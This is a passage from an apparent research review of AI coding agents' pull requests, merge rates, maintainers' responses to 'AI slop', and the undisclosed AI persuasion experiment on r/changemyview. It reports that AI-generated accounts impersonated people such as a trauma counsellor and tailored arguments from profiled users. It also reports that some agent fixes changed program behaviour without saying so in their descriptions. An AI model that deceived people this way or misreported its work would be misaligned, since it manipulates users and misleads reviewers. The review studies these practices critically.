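| Refactoring bot | Small clean-ups | Yes | Yes | 10 of 14 |
| Marcilio and co-authors | Small clean-ups | No, people submitted them | Yes | 84% of 38 |

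Both trials with prior agreement had much higher merge rates than tool-recommender-bot. Their changes were also safer, and projects that agree to receive clean-ups probably want them. Consent, disclosure and the type of change vary together here, so the merge rates can't show how much each one mattered.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

The clearest case of a community discovering concealed AI comes from outside software. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose mind changes can award the commenter a "delta". Researchers from the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI could change people's views there. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025, and that humans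 reviewed the comments before posting.

The accounts did not disclose that they were automated, and some claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers also used a separate AI to guess users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the replies could be more persuasive.

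People responded well to the accounts while they were undetected. In a statement quoted in Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the researchers counted more than 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports more than 1,700 comments, or about one delta for every 12 comments. It also reports that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans. That comparison doesn't measure the benefit of concealment, because doing so would require similar comments from accounts openly labelled as AI. Much of the persuasive effect may have come from the false life stories and tailored arguments.

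The researchers then told the moderators, the volunteers who run the forum, about the experiment, which they called a disclosure step. In April 2025 the moderators alerted the forum's 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025). Their announcement, copied in the AI Incident Database, includes their ethical objections, notice of a formal complaint and a list of the accounts. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced legal demands against the researchers.

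The university took a milder view. According to the blog post *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality*, an ethics board had approved the study, and the chair of the university's ethics commission maintained that it had done "little harm" and yielded important insights. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but thought the benefits justified it. However, the insights may be doubtful too, because some of the users whose minds the AI appeared to change may themselves have been undisclosed bots.

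The ethics statement in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, lists several objections from the community: nobody had consented, the forum banned undisclosed automation, the accounts impersonated people, and the researchers had personalised the messages without permission. The dispute therefore can't show how users would have reacted to undisclosed AI alone. An AI that argued honestly without inventing a traumatic past might have caused much less anger, as Luc Esape apparently did.

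### Why concealment can pay for one person and cost everyone else

These cases suggest an argument about why disclosure is difficult to sustain:

1. People judge a contribution less favourably if they know that a machine produced it.
2. A contributor can therefore gain acceptance by concealing the machine's role.
3. When a community discovers concealment, its members become less trusting, including towards people who did nothing wrong.
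4. The person who conceals gets the benefit, while the whole community shares the loss of trust.
5. So some people will conceal even when everyone would be better off if nobody did.

A little algebra shows how the incentive works. Let $a$ be the chance of acceptance with disclosure and $b$ the chance with concealment. Let $V$ be the value of an accepted contribution to the contributor, $q$ the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and $L$ what the contributor would then lose. For someone who cares only about these costs and benefits, concealment pays if

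$$(b - a)\,V > q\,L$$

If 40% of contributions were accepted with disclosure and 50% with concealment, and the chance of discovery were 2% (all invented figures), a contributor would benefit from concealment unless being caught did them more harm than losing five accepted contributions. This calculation leaves out the damage to other people's trust because the contributor doesn't bear it.

Murgia and colleagues measured the penalty for disclosure, but they did so for answers to questions and in successive runs. The refactoring trial suggests that the penalty may be small when a team has agreed to the bot and its changes are easy to check. In that case $b$ is close to $a$, and there is little reason to conceal the bot. The incentive to conceal is probably greatest for a stranger whose contribution takes a lot of work to verify. Many people who submit an AI agent's code to a project they don't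 know are in this position.

Developers and forum users accepted concealed work, but the claim that they accepted it *because* it was concealed is inferred from the Stack Overflow result. Neither Repairnator nor the Reddit experiment measured it. The chance of discovery, $q$, is also unknown. Both teams revealed their own deception, so neither case shows how often a community would have found out by itself. If $q$ is very low, harsher punishments will do little to discourage concealment.

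The moderators' complaint and Reddit's legal demands show that the Zurich experiment offended people, but not that users afterwards trusted strangers less, posted less or accused more humans of being bots. In the blog post on the Reddit experiment, a commentator predicts that people will retreat to private groups where they can more easily verify that others are human. That is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers could compare how often the forum's users replied to new accounts before and after the announcement, with a similar forum as a control.

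People also disagree about whether the penalty for disclosure is unfair. Monperrus and colleagues treat it as a bias against machines, and if two patches are identical, it is hard to see why their author should matter. But a reviewer rarely knows that a bot's patch is as good as a human's. Someone with twenty minutes for a review may reasonably use the author's identity to decide how closely to look, as the students did with teammates who had made mistakes before. In that case, concealing the bot's identity removes a prejudice but also deprives the reviewer of information about where errors are likely to be.

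### Consent and accuracy

The developers who reviewed Luc's five merged patches found them good enough to accept, but didn't know they were giving their time to an experiment. Accurate patches are a better excuse for this than useless ones, since the projects got something back, but they don't mean the developers agreed to take part.

Disclosure doesn't amount to permission either. If Brown and Parnin had labelled every pull request as a bot's work, 52 projects would still have received a recommendation they hadn't requested. Willison calls the Reddit comments "unrequested and undisclosed", and a label would have addressed only the second complaint.

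A reviewer who knows which contribution is fake can no longer judge it without bias, but researchers can ask for consent without revealing which one it is. A team could ask maintainers to agree that, at some point in the next six months, some pull requests will come from bots under human names. It could then assign the names at random and explain everything afterwards. The students in the refactoring trial consented about two months before the bot arrived, so asking well in advance is practical. For a large forum, *How Far Did They Go?* suggests also consulting the community, since a breach of shared rules affects people who never replied to one of the accounts.

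Such a study would probably underestimate the penalty for disclosure, because maintainers who volunteer for an experiment with bots are likely to be more tolerant of them than those who refuse. The volunteers might also review every newcomer more suspiciously for six months, and part of that burden would fall on real newcomers who had not agreed to the experiment.

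## Repository records of pull requests by AI coding agents

Researchers can count an AI agent's pull requests only if the agent or its user leaves a recognisable trace. In 2025, popular projects merged most of the traceable pull requests, but in one study merge rates ranged from about 45% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Much of the difference seems to depend on who ran the agent and who had permission to merge, so a high merge rate doesn't show that a community welcomed the agent.

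### How researchers identify agents' work

The largest collection, AIDev, began with simple searches described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Its creators looked for Devin's bot account and for branches (named lines of work in a repository) with names starting with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". For Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, they searched for a line crediting Claude as co-author.

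Such traces are easy to remove, for example by renaming the branch or deleting the credit line. They also don't show how much the agent did, since a person may have rewritten most of the code before submitting it.

Undisclosed AI use makes agent and human pull requests look more alike than they are, because some of the "human" ones contain AI code, as Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. If a fifth of the human group were really agents' work, and projects merged it as often as declared agent work, an observed gap of 7 percentage points in merge rates would mean a true gap of nearly 9.

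Second, the agent group lacks pull requests from people who concealed their use of an agent, and this could bias the merge rate either way. The recorded rate is too high if these people were mostly strangers submitting poor code, and too low if they were mostly careful developers who reworked the code until the agent's part no longer seemed worth mentioning. Since strangers probably have the most reason to conceal AI use, the records are likely to be weakest on uninvited agents.

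### The AIDev dataset

Many of the studies rest on AIDev, which grew quickly during 2025.

| Version | Data up to | All agent pull requests | Those in popular repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 22 June 2025 | 456,535 | 7,122 (over 500 stars) |
| Main release | 1 August 2025 | 932,791 | 33,596 (over 100 stars) |
| Fourth version | 24 October 2025 | 2.7 million | 71,677 (over 100 stars) |

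Most researchers use the subset of the main release that covers repositories with over 100 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. Li and colleagues also collected reviews, comments and linked issues for this subset. The subset leaves out about 96% of the pull requests, including those in small and personal projects. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the subset and Claude Code opened only 459, so an overall merge rate for "AI agents" mostly reflects Codex's pull requests.

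AIDev also has a comparison group of 6,618 pull requests with no sign of an agent. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that they date from January to June 2025. Li and colleagues drew them from repositories with more than 500 stars, so they don't match the larger agent subset.

### Claude Code and the same people's other work

Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 pull requests marked "Generated with Claude Code" with 567 that the same people had submitted to the same 157 projects without declared AI help. The marked pull requests came from repositories with at least 10 stars and dated from 24 February to 30 April 2025, the first nine weeks after the tool's release. Those still open were left out.

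| | With Claude Code | Same people, no declared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, out of those merged or closed | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged pull requests that needed no changes | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median length of description | 355 words | 56 words |

Only the differences in merge rate and description length were statistically significant. Among the 214 merged Claude Code pull requests that changed after submission, 47.7% needed bug fixes and 29.0% needed documentation changes. In 41.1% of them, Claude was credited as co-author on some of the later commits, so people didn't always make these changes themselves.

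The study's main strength is that it compares people with themselves, so a contributor's reputation in the project is the same on both sides of the comparison. But this also restricts the sample. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 pull requests, nearly a quarter of those they had found, because they couldn't find enough other work by the same people in the same project. This would have excluded any newcomer who had submitted only AI-generated code.

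Timing may also explain part of the 7-point gap. To find enough human pull requests, the researchers went back as far as April 2024. Of the 238 human pull requests from the same nine weeks as the agent's, 87.0% were merged. That leaves a gap of about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

### Differences between agents and tasks

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) compared five agents using AIDev's August 2025 subset. It calculated the merge rate as a share of all submitted pull requests, including those still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used the same subset but left out open pull requests.

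| Agent | Pull requests | Average across tasks | Documentation | Bug fixes | Open ones excluded, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 92% | 82% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 67% | 74% | 68% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 66% | 75% | 57% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 55% | 71% | 43% | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 45% | 61% | 42% | 55.0% |

The "average across tasks" gives every type of task equal weight, so Copilot's 15 code style changes count as much as its 1,993 bug fixes. Copilot does better in the last column because more than a fifth of its pull requests were still open, compared with about 4% of Codex's. Its figure can be 45% or 55% depending on the measure, and each alone gives a rather different impression of the agent.

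Every agent had a higher acceptance rate for documentation than for bug fixes. A mistake in documentation won't crash the program, and reviewers can judge prose without running any code. Performance improvements had the lowest acceptance rates for most agents, at 27% for Copilot and 68% for Codex.

In AIDev's first version, where the Codex and human pull requests all came from repositories with over 500 stars, projects had merged 64% of Codex's pull requests by June 2025, and the human rate was at least 15 points higher. Codex appears to do slightly better than people when compared with the 82.6% merge rate that Nakashima and colleagues give for human pull requests, but those human pull requests come from more popular repositories than Codex's.

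Codex's pull requests also attracted very little discussion. They received an average of 0.05 comments from people, compared with 1.31 for Copilot's, and 98.2% of Codex's had no review comments. This may be because its work needed no discussion or because nobody was reviewing it.

Comparing comments from the same reviewer is one way to look for differences in the agents' code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examines comments by CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer. CodeRabbit labelled 49.0% of its comments on Copilot's pull requests as potential problems and 10.5% as suggestions to restructure the code. On Claude Code's pull requests, 35.0% of its comments were suggestions to restructure. The agents' work therefore probably differs, though perhaps only because people give them different tasks. Because these figures are shares of comments, they don't show which agent's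 code had more faults.

### Who submits and who merges

Several of these rates are well above the 37% that Wyrich and colleagues found for bots, mostly dependency bots, in 2019 and 2020. The bots' rate was low partly because dependency bots withdraw their own outdated proposals. Agents are usually asked for a particular change, often by someone who belongs to the project, as when a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot. The higher rates therefore don't mean that maintainers prefer agents.

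In *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026), Qi, Li and colleagues show how much depends on the person using the agent. They searched the October 2025 version of AIDev for performance fixes, which are changes meant to make software run faster or use less memory. Screening by language models and checks by hand left 1,262 fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. Projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 that were no longer open.

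Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit pull requests from the personal account of whoever runs the agent. Of the pull requests that were merged, the same person merged 81% for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules submit from bot accounts, so somebody else has to merge their work. Merge rates were generally higher for the agents that use personal accounts, at 73% for Codex and Claude Code compared with 50% for Copilot and 30% for Devin, although Cursor's rate was only 42%.

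People merged 306 pull requests from their own agents, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97% had no written comment from anyone. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, merged a Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save the result of a calculation for reuse, but the code never set a value it relied on, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

Qi and colleagues also compared all the pull requests that agents and people opened in five repositories between January and June 2025. Devin opened nearly all of the agents' pull requests in those repositories.

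| | Agents (1,059) | People (953) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone else | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Unlike Devin, many of the human contributors could merge their own work without approval. If projects had merged unapproved human pull requests at the same 12% rate as Devin's, the overall human rate would have been about 57%. More than half of the 39-point gap therefore comes from this difference in merge rights.

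The difference in approval is better evidence of how reviewers treated the agents. It was largest in crewAI, where someone other than the author approved 205 of 284 human pull requests but only 31 of the agents' 283. In one crewAI pull request, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated some results. A maintainer's account posted an automated review, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later for inactivity. About a month later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

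The code was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference. But the developer may have asked a colleague for a quick review, which Devin could not do in the same way. The students' refactoring bot had the same problem.

### A repository's history with an agent

Qi and colleagues also counted how many pull requests by the same agent a repository had merged before each performance fix arrived.

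| The repository's history with the agent | Share of fixes merged |
|---|---|
| Had never received its work | 37% |
| Had received its work but merged none | 31% |
| Had merged 1 to 4 pull requests | 51% |
| Had merged 5 to 19 | 58% |
| Had merged 20 or more | 70% |

This could be because maintainers trust an agent more after seeing it do good work, and so accept more of it. It could also be a selection effect. Repositories that merge agents' work readily from the start are the ones that reach 20 merges, so they would have a high rate even if nobody's opinion changed.

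Selection can produce this pattern. Suppose 100 lenient repositories merge 80% of an agent's pull requests, and 100 strict ones merge 20%. On average, 80 lenient repositories and 20 strict ones will merge the agent's first pull request, and this group will merge 68% of the next ones. The other 100 repositories, which rejected the first, will merge only 32%. The agent's record in a repository therefore helps predict whether its next pull request will be merged, even though no repository has changed its behaviour.

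Several of the findings are consistent with selection. Repositories that had previously accepted at most 40% of pull requests from any agent merged 33% of the fixes, while those that had accepted over 90% merged 84%. Adding the particular agent's record to a statistical model that already included this general rate improved the fit only slightly, from 0.232 to 0.246 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over a model with no explanatory factors. The two measures overlap heavily, though, so the model can't separate them cleanly. In the repositories most open to agents, 97% of the merged Codex fixes had no review from anyone else, so many of those long records must come from people repeatedly accepting their own agent's work.

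Copilot's fixes provide the best evidence for trust, because somebody else has to merge them. When people merged a fix without comment, the repository had typically merged 13 of Copilot's earlier pull requests, compared with 1.5 when they closed a fix without comment. Self-merging can't explain this difference, but maintainers who had been lenient from the beginning would produce the same one.

A third possibility is that people who use an agent for months learn which tasks it does well and stop giving it the others. Its merge rate would then rise even if reviewers did not trust it more.

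Researchers could test these explanations by following individual repositories and comparing an agent's first five pull requests with those after its twentieth. If selection were the only cause, the rate in each repository would stay roughly flat. If the rate rose, they would still have to check whether the tasks had become easier. Qi and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they caution that an agent's record is a measure of history rather than trust. For now, selection is the safer explanation for much of the difference because it doesn't require anyone's attitude to have changed.

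### Why agents' pull requests fail

Most rejected pull requests, whether from agents or people, close without an explanation. Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from people. They found no stated reason for rejecting 69.0% of the agents' pull requests and 62.4% of the people's. Some people submit an agent's code as an experiment and close the pull request themselves the same day, so a missing explanation does not always mean that a maintainer ignored the work.

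Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found a reason far more often, although they used the same August 2025 data. Of 8,106 bug fixes, projects had merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% and left the rest open. The researchers examined 326 of the closed ones and classified only 4.0% as closed without a reason. The main causes were:

- another pull request had already solved the problem (22.1%)
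- the change failed tests (18.1%)
- the fix was wrong or incomplete (15.3%)
- the pull request had been inactive for too long (9.2%)
- a review began but nobody finished it (5.5%)
- nobody reviewed it at all (4.6%)

The two studies probably differ because Alam and colleagues also looked at the code, the commit history and the circumstances of the closure, while Nakashima and colleagues relied on the discussion. A failed test is a plausible reason for closing a pull request, but it doesn't prove that a maintainer looked at the result.

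The overall percentages also hide large differences between agents. Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 failures blamed on tests, and Devin for 27 of the 30 blamed on inactivity. Copilot's most common problem was that another pull request had solved the issue first. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that Ehsani and co-authors likewise found that most rejections involved duplicated work, failed builds and tests, or reviewers who abandoned the pull request.

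Devin can automatically close its own pull requests after seven days without activity, which partly explains its inactivity problem. This works like a stale bot, but with a much shorter limit than most projects use. Of the 37 performance fixes closed this way, 26 had no message from a person. The records count these pull requests as rejected, though perhaps nobody decided against them.

Even the rejection rate depends on which pull requests researchers count. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study by Abujadallah and co-authors that found a 46.41% rejection rate for agents' fixes in AIDev, compared with Alam and colleagues' 26.1%. Excluding Codex and open pull requests raises Alam and colleagues' rate to 46.42%, so the two studies may well differ only in which pull requests they include.

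Open distrust of AI was very rarely the reason for rejection. Nakashima and colleagues found it in one of 545 rejected agent pull requests, and Watanabe and colleagues in one of 92. Distrust may be a more common reason than these counts suggest, because a maintainer who distrusts AI can close a pull request without saying so.

### What reviewers object to

When reviewers comment, they mostly raise the same kinds of objections they would raise to a person's code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on specific lines of code in 3,177 agent pull requests. Correctness was the most common of their 12 themes, followed by restructuring, documentation and style, according to Farrag. The number of comments matches AIDev's complete set for August 2025, so the analysis probably includes some by automated reviewers. It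 covers fewer than a tenth of the pull requests in the subset, because the others had no such comments.

Unlike Haider and Zimmermann, Farrag, also writing in October 2026, had a human comparison group, and he used much newer data, from December 2024 to September 2026. He counted how often reviewers mentioned existing code outside the proposed change, for example to point out a function that the contributor should have used. Such references appeared in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, though his method misses many of them. They were more common in larger repositories, where there is more existing code to overlook. The pattern was similar for human pull requests, and he found no robust difference specific to agents.

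Copilot ran into this kind of objection at GitButler, a tool for managing code changes. Its pull request added a 140-line component that temporarily stored a user's name and email address to avoid repeated lookups. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a system for storing such results.

Reviewers may also prefer changes that replace code over those that add it. Deletions typically made up 26% of the changed lines in the merged performance fixes, compared with 15% in the rejected ones. Of the 74 repositories with both merged and rejected fixes, 50 had a larger share of deletions in the merged ones. So the content of a fix seems to matter, even if a repository's history predicts the outcome better.

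A study of 278,790 review conversations, also summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. But according to Farrag, Khelifi and co-authors found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of humans'. Both findings can be true if people accept many agents' pull requests without review or ignore them, while the ones they do review take more rounds.

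### What newer models may have changed

All of the merge rates and reasons for failure above come from pull requests opened before November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then. The findings about code, including the shares of fixes that failed tests or didn't solve the problem, are therefore the most likely to be out of date.

Qi and colleagues ran some of the agents' performance fixes. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered an adequate improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. The researchers could reproduce the claimed gain in six of 23 rejected fixes that had come with a measurement. They chose and tested the merged and rejected fixes differently, so these results don't show whether maintainers picked the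 better ones. Current agents might do much better on all of these tests.

Findings about reviewers depend less on the model. Projects merged 55% of the performance fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that didn't, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejections. An agent that supplies better evidence won't gain much if reviewers don't look at it. Reviewers' habits could still change as agents become more reliable, either because they trust the agents more or because there is too much work to check.

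Better code alone would not have helped Devin at crewAI, where the project later accepted the same two-line deletion from a person.

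## Studies of unwanted AI contributions and the defences against them

Maintainers close nearly all the pull requests they call AI slop, usually within hours. Pull requests from traceable agents were merged much more often, partly because many people merged their own agents' work. Some projects now reject suspect contributions automatically, and a few do so based on who sent them. None of the studies here measured how often these defences reject contributions the project would have wanted.

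### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, published in November 2026, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with a term such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. They chose this method because maintainers often rename or label pull requests this way. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 people in 76 repositories.

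The earliest dates from July 2024. There were 13 in September 2025, 50 in October, and more than 320 a month from May to July 2026, when the data end. Part of the rise may come from the spread of the word "slop", since a maintainer who closed a similar pull request in 2024 would probably have used a different word.

Projects closed 1,748 of the pull requests (97.9%) without merging them, half of these within about six and a half hours. They merged 11 and left 27 open. The median pull request added 33 lines and changed two files, so AI-written rewrites too large for anyone to review were not typical.

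The researchers read the 1,779 pull requests that were still available. Two-thirds linked to an issue, so they at least appeared to address something the project had discussed. Only 13.9% of the contributors disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. In 4.1% of the pull requests, the contributor protested, for example by denying that they had used AI or asking the maintainer to reopen the pull request.

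Raskin and colleagues take the low rate of protest as partial reassurance that maintainers had not often mistaken inexperienced people's work for AI output. The low rate isn't very reassuring, because a newcomer may leave without protesting when a maintainer renames their first contribution "slop".

### What a sample of labelled pull requests can't show

The 97.9% is weak evidence of how AI contributions fare in general, because maintainers mostly apply the label to work they have decided to reject. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-assisted pull requests, merges 60, closes 40, and labels 15 of the closed ones as slop. A search for the label would find only those 15 and show a merge rate of zero, although the project merged most of the AI-assisted pull requests.

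The disclosure figure of 13.9% has a similar problem. It may be too low for AI contributors as a whole, because people who disclose AI use and explain their changes well may avoid the label. But disclosure also makes AI use easier to spot, which could make the figure too high.

The researchers found slop in 76 of 10,000 repositories, but they treat their count as a lower bound because the search missed projects that use different words for slop, close it without labelling it, or delete it. Seven pull requests disappeared between the first collection and the researchers' reading of them.

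Two repositories supplied 42% of the sample. The transformers library, which runs AI models, had 454 pull requests, and click, a toolkit for command-line programs, had 291. The pooled figures therefore partly reflect the habits of these two groups of maintainers, which matters most when interpreting the reasons maintainers gave.

### The reasons maintainers gave

Raskin and colleagues sorted the maintainers' comments into 24 categories, counting a pull request more than once if maintainers gave several reasons. The table lists the most common categories, along with failed builds.

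| Maintainers' reason for closing or labelling | All repositories | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| The change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me", with nothing more specific | 117 | 79 |
| The change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The contributor's profile | 82 | 68 |
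| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| The fix was wrong | 64 | 56 |
| The build failed | 42 | 40 |

Two repositories, Transformers and click, account for 339 of the 439 pull requests closed without a stated reason. Maintainers gave no reason for closing about 46% of the slop pull requests in these two repositories, compared with about 10% in the other 74. The pooled figure alone therefore makes silent closure seem much more widespread than it is.

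According to the paper's abstract, most of the pull requests had no stated reason, but the 439 counted as having none are only about a quarter of the 1,779 examined. The true number may be somewhat higher, because some pull requests must have no entry at all. Maintainers' and bots' reasons add up to only 1,760, even though some pull requests had several.

The silence could come from fatigue, a policy of not arguing with people who send slop, or discussions held elsewhere. Some projects warn contributors of this in advance. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) quotes the database project rqlite, which says it may close apparent slop "without comment".

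Some of the stated reasons are more useful to a contributor than others. Anyone can check whether a build failed, and the contributor can try to fix it. "Looks AI to me" gives them nothing to fix, and someone who wrote the code by hand has no obvious way to prove it. Maintainers also have trouble proving that AI was used. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) quotes a developer who thought a comment "smells like AI but I just can't prove it".

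Most reviewers don't reject AI work on principle. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people with experience of code review and asked how likely they were, once a change had passed the automated tests, to accept it without asking for more explanation. For refactoring, 52.3% were likely to accept a human's change and 19.7% an AI's. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. The answers suggest that reviewers want someone to explain an AI's change before they accept it.

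### Falling merge rates for one-time contributors

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, 2026) avoided the problem with labels by counting all human pull requests in 294 popular repositories, whether or not anyone suspected AI. The title compares slop to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests. Like Khatoonabadi and colleagues, the researchers compared what happened with a projection, here for 2025 and based on data from 2023 and 2024.

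| Contributors | Pull requests in 2025, against the projection | Merge rate, against the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.8% more | 1.1% lower |
| Recurring contributors | 6.9% more | 3.5% lower |
| One-time contributors | 5.8% more | 18.2% lower |

One-time contributors are people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a repository. The percentages are relative changes, so an 18.2% lower merge rate means a rate of about 41% instead of the projected 50% or so.

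Most of the increase in volume came from recurring contributors, who submitted about 497 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week. One-time contributors submitted about 25, which over 294 repositories is one extra pull request per repository every twelve weeks. Some repositories surely received far more, and volunteers could still have struggled if the typical submission became harder to judge. But AI may have affected these projects more by increasing the output of existing contributors than by bringing in one-time contributors.

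The three merge rate estimates are also inconsistent. Recurring contributors submitted about 95% of the pull requests, and their merge rate was about 3 percentage points below the projection. The rate for one-time contributors was 9 points below, so the overall rate should have been about 3 points below, but the study reports a drop of only 1 point. It made a separate projection for each group, so the results did not have to agree. The size of each drop is therefore less certain than a figure like 18.18% implies.

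Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI, and they had no comparison group unaffected by it. They chose January 2025 as the starting point because complaints about AI contributions became common that year. As a check, they tested a false starting point one year earlier. They found no false effect for pull requests overall, but they did find one for issues, so they treat their findings about issues with caution. They don't report the same check for one-time contributors, the group with the most striking result.

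The merge rate could have fallen because submissions got worse or because maintainers became warier. If reviewers became readier to reject contributors they didn't know after a few bad experiences, the rate would fall even for newcomers whose work was as good as before.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) examines "good first issues", tasks that maintainers set aside for beginners. It reports that the merge rate for newcomers' pull requests on these tasks was stable at first and then fell from 61.9% to 42.2%. The paper describes the connection between this decline and AI as anecdotal.

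### Review time as a shared resource

Baltes, Cheong and Treude based their first study on 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day, and a reviewer complained of feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The researchers found the posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so the sample shows how people who see a problem describe it but can't be used to estimate how many people have it.

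In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, the same three researchers argue that slop creates a tragedy of the commons in which the shared resource is reviewers' time. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's original example, each herder gains from adding another animal to a shared pasture, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so each has a reason to keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

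An illustration with invented numbers shows how cheaper code changes the incentive. Suppose a contributor values a merged pull request as much as 200 minutes of their own time, perhaps because it will impress employers. If $p$ is the chance that the project merges it, submitting is worthwhile when

$$p \times 200 > \text{minutes needed to produce it}$$

Writing the change by hand takes 120 minutes, so it needs a better than 60% chance of success to be worthwhile for the contributor. Generating it takes ten minutes, so a chance above 5% is enough. The contributor might then generate ten pull requests, each with a 10% chance of success and each taking 30 minutes to review.

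| | Contributor | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 100 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Expected result | One merge, worth 200 minutes | One usable change |

The contributor benefits, but the reviewers spend five hours on a single change that a maintainer with an agent might have produced in minutes. If they would otherwise have reviewed ten handwritten pull requests, each with a 60% chance of being merged, the project gains one merged change and loses six. The people who wrote those six bear part of the loss though they did nothing to cause it, so the problem is one of shared resources as well as a matter between one contributor and one reviewer.

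Better models don't necessarily solve this. If nine of the ten generated changes were good, reviewing them would be much more worthwhile, but it would still take the reviewers five hours. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, reported in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared, but accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in large numbers, often hundreds of lines long.

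The comparison with a pasture is weaker in one respect, because maintainers can refuse to review a contribution. If they can recognise slop in two minutes, ten pull requests take them 20 minutes instead of 300. Spending another five minutes explaining each rejection would raise the total to 70, which gives them a good reason to close slop without comment. But maintainers are most likely to mistake a clumsy newcomer for a careless AI user when they look for only two minutes.

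Maintainers can also add to the problem. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) explains why the company behind tldraw, a drawing tool with public source code, decided to automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. Ruiz, who runs the company, had been using an AI script to turn rough notes into detailed issues. Some of these issues described bugs that didn't exist, and outsiders then used AI tools to write polished fixes for them. Before AI, nobody would have spent hours on such a vague request.

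Ruiz has no objection to AI-written code and expects the tldraw team to use it. The outsiders had not considered whether the issue made sense, and they did not know the project well enough to judge. Ruiz argues that if writing the code is the easy part, a stranger's code may be worth less than nothing to a project, because someone still has to review it.

Baltes and colleagues are more hopeful about outside contributions. They base their proposals on the principles of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that sustained shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. They propose that projects ask for evidence that each contribution was checked, whether or not AI helped, and return incomplete ones with a request for whatever is missing. Contributors would face limits only after repeated violations, and could ask a designated maintainer to settle a dispute.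 Nobody has yet compared projects that follow these proposals with projects that don't.

### How automated defences work

Bots closed 5.9% of the closed pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample, or 10.2% without the two largest repositories. They relied on a few simple checks:

- **A missing template or description.** The bot checks whether the contributor filled in the project's form. This was the most common type, in line with other breaches of the contribution rules.
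- **Missing proof of testing.** Refined GitHub, a browser extension, closes pull requests that don't include evidence such as a screenshot.
- **A suspicious account.** At transformers, a bot flags new accounts and accounts that have copied an unusually large number of repositories within 24 hours.
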